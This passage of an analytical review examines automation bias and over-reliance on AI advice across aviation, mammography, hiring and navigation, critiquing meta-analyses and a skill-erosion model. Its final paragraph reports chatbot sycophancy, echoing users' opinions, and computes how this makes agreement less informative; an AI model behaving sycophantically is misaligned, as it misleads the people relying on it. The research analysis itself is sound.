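rate = e × s × a

where *e* is the share of cases with wrong advice, *s* the share of those in which the person was right at first, and *a* the share of those in which the person then gives way. If *e* is 25%, *s* is 70% and *a* is 40%, the rate is 7%. With a tool that is wrong in only 5% of cases, the same people would have a rate of 1.4%. Similar rates in different specialties are therefore weak evidence that clinicians in those specialties behave alike.

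Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong output from decision-support software makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone would be wrong in 40% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 50%.

A fairer comparison uses the change in accuracy from working alone to working with a tool that is wrong. Three of the experiments already described allow it:

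| Participants and task | Correct without the tool | Correct when the tool was wrong | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator, events on which the aid failed | 99% | 47% | −52 |
| Mammogram readers, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | −32 |
| Mammogram readers, healthy women the AI flagged | 21% | 39% | +18 |
| Members of the public, reasoning problems | 46% | 32% | −14 |

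Wrong output made people less accurate in all three domains, but not with every kind of error. The size of the loss depends partly on how many answers people would have got right alone. As a share of those answers, the losses were 52% for the students, 45% for the mammogram readers and 31% for the puzzle solvers. The puzzle solvers' estimated loss rises to nearly 60% when limited to problems on which they consulted the chatbot. The ranking of the domains therefore depends on the calculation, and it would be unwise to apply a percentage from one domain to another.

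Driving and programming are missing from the table because the studies of them lack comparable figures.

Romeo and Conti's review also includes no studies on driving or programming. Its 35 studies, with 19,774 participants, include 11 in healthcare and others in finance, defence and recruitment. The reviewers excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. Almost half of the participants came from a single study of aircraft identification. The review identifies trust and task complexity as the main influences on automation bias, but it summarises the studies without pooling their results, so it cannot show whether the bias is larger in one domain than in another.

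Three studies in the review found no general tendency to follow AI. In one, people in the Netherlands decided whether to end teachers' contracts, and were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. Another tested 124 police officers, and the third was about mental health diagnosis. All three suggest that people accept AI advice mainly when it agrees with what they already think.

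Romeo and Conti reply that these studies do not explain why people sometimes follow wrong advice they say they distrust. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but still relied on it. Both kinds of behaviour may occur. Police officers and teachers' managers usually have an opinion before they see the advice, whereas a visitor to a strange city has no opinion about the route for the phone to confirm. Findings about drivers may therefore be a poor guide to what professionals do when they already have an opinion.

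Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a broader meta-analysis in 2024, covering 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse by that measure on tasks that involved a decision, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Results about choosing a diagnosis may therefore not hold for writing a program, even if the same person uses the same model for both.

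People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A phone with traffic data is usually better than its owner at choosing a fast route, so advising people to rely more on their own judgement could do more harm in navigation than in a field where people still outperform the tool.

### The same experiment with different tasks

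Comparing separate studies mixes differences between domains with differences in participants, tools and measures. An experiment that changes only the task avoids this problem. Romeo and Conti describe one by Cao and colleagues, in which 40 people did a spatial reasoning task and estimated the number of objects in a picture. When people had less time for the final decision, the AI's suggestion generally influenced them more. But in the spatial task, which took more logical thought, they were better at resisting its suggestions, even when rushed. If time pressure has different effects on two short laboratory tasks, its effect on pathologists is a poor predictor of its effect on programmers.

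Other results carry over only partly. Skitka's students showed no general preference for the computer in the aeroplane, car or nuclear scenarios, but how much they favoured action depended on the danger. In the online experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI did worse afterwards on both fractions and reading, but the gap was about twice as large for reading. Each experiment had different participants, so chance may explain some of that difference.

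*Check the box!*, a 2023 study by Kupfer and colleagues, tested whether two remedies from aviation also work in hiring. Its 93 participants chose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. This agrees with results from the flight simulator, where teaching people about automation bias reduced one kind of error. Emphasising people's responsibility, which had also helped in flight simulations, made no significant difference in the hiring task.

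Reviewers disagree about whether making people responsible for outcomes reduces their deference to tools. Romeo and Conti write that accountability "lacks empirical support" as a remedy, while Bengio and colleagues list it among the remedies proposed in older automation research. The recruitment study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The kind of responsibility may also matter. The simulator studies made people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so a hospital can't assume that simply reminding doctors they are responsible would have the same effect.

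### Whether the same people over-rely everywhere

If over-reliance were a stable trait, a driver who obeys every instruction would also over-rely on a chatbot. Two studies in Romeo and Conti's review had conflicting results on whether a general tendency to trust predicts reliance. Küper and colleagues had 223 people classify skin lesions, and those who were more trusting in general trusted the system more and so over-relied on it more. Klingbeil and colleagues had 319 people play a financial game with advice, and those who were more trusting in general relied on the advice less. In both studies, people who were more trusting in the particular situation relied more on the help they were given.

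Experience with one tool may affect how people treat another. In a study by Duan and colleagues, 45 people analysed reconnaissance photographs with AI or human teammates. Participants who came to trust one AI tended to trust others too, whereas people seldom extend trust from one person to another. Years of good directions from a phone might also make someone readier to believe a chatbot, but the study did not test two tools that different. Krakauer cites experiments in which offloading on one task increased offloading on the next, but these show a short-term effect, not a stable trait.

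A direct test would give the same people wrong directions, wrong diagnoses and faulty code, and check whether those who accept one kind of error also accept the others. Each person would have to see many errors. Suppose people accept half of wrong outputs on average, and individuals' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With six wrong outputs per task, about half of the variation in scores would be due to chance, and a fairly strong true correlation of 0.6 between two tasks would be measured as about 0.3. With 24, it would be measured as about 0.5. But so many errors would also teach people to distrust the tool, so researchers would have to spread them among several hundred correct outputs.

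### Old automation and new AI

Bengio and colleagues use research on older automation as a guide to AI, with some caution. They describe omission and commission errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, then cite studies of AI-assisted diagnosis and other decisions as evidence that automation bias persists. They add that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This use of the analogy is defensible because they infer only that the effect carries over to AI and leave its size to be measured. They are less careful with the Polish colonoscopy study, reporting a drop of about 6% when the detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth.

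Drawing on evidence from aviation and older medical software, *Black Box Warning* (2023) predicted that language models would lead doctors into errors, such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient with a fungal infection. In one study it cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. The 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues found that physicians did diagnose less accurately when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, by 14 points. The older evidence was enough to predict the direction of this effect but not its size.

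Krakauer goes further and proposes a single mechanism for all tools. What decides whether people keep their skill, in his model, is how much they knew beforehand and how "transparent" the tool is, meaning how much of its working a user can reconstruct mentally. A map is transparent and a GPS device is not. If *ι* is skill, *x* the share of steps the person leaves to the tool and *τ* its transparency, then

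dι/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − ι) − μxι

where *r* and *μ* set how fast people gain and lose skill. Krakauer concludes that a sufficiently opaque tool erodes skill however expert the user is.

That result is largely built into the equation. Even if a person does every step alone (*x* = 0), their skill only approaches the tool's transparency, *τ*. Krakauer's simulation also starts each person at or below that ceiling, so a taxi driver with a skill of 0.9 who gets a device with a transparency of 0.3 starts at 0.3 before using it. Comparing maps with GPS does not isolate the effect of transparency, because people who read a map also plan the route themselves. Krakauer puts language models on both sides of that contrast, depending on whether people reconstruct and verify the output or just accept it, which makes how people use a tool at least as important as the kind of tool.

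Mitchell and colleagues draw on the older research too, but argue that AI agents make oversight harder. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they need to step in. They say agents add new difficulties, because there may be no single correct answer to check an agent's output against. Agents also produce plans, commands and text faster than anyone can review them, and users have to pursue their own goals while supervising them.

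A new difference between two cases does not always weaken the analogy between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that Mars could support life. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but the warmth makes life more likely. Similarly, the volume of an agent's work makes errors harder to check for, which is a reason to expect people to accept more of them. Students in the cockpit experiment missed errors they could have seen at a glance, and people who skip easy checks will probably skip hard ones too. But fewer of the accepted errors would count as over-reliance, because people often could not have known better.

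A more basic difference is that some AI output, such as an essay, has no right answer, though much code and many diagnoses do turn out right or wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which writing with a chatbot moved people's own opinions towards those the chatbot suggested. Neither the cockpit experiments nor the formulas for over-reliance provide a way to classify that shift as a mistake.

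Some problems attributed to AI also occur in satellite navigation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a machine-learning system may go on making confident predictions about a kind of case that was absent from its training data. A phone can likewise direct a driver onto an unsuitable track with no change of voice to signal doubt. Fluent language might make AI's errors more persuasive than those of older software, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving doctors the same wrong diagnoses as a bare label, as a written explanation or in a conversation.

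Conversation introduces a problem that the older research hardly covers. Chatbots often tell people what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A cockpit aid gives the same warning whatever the pilot believes, so its agreement with the pilot is separate evidence. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If they judge independently, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the chatbot repeats the doctor's opinion in half of the cases, that figure falls to 86%, and if it always does so, to 80%. A doctor who tells the chatbot their own answer before asking for its opinion could therefore make its agreement less informative, even if they have thought carefully first.
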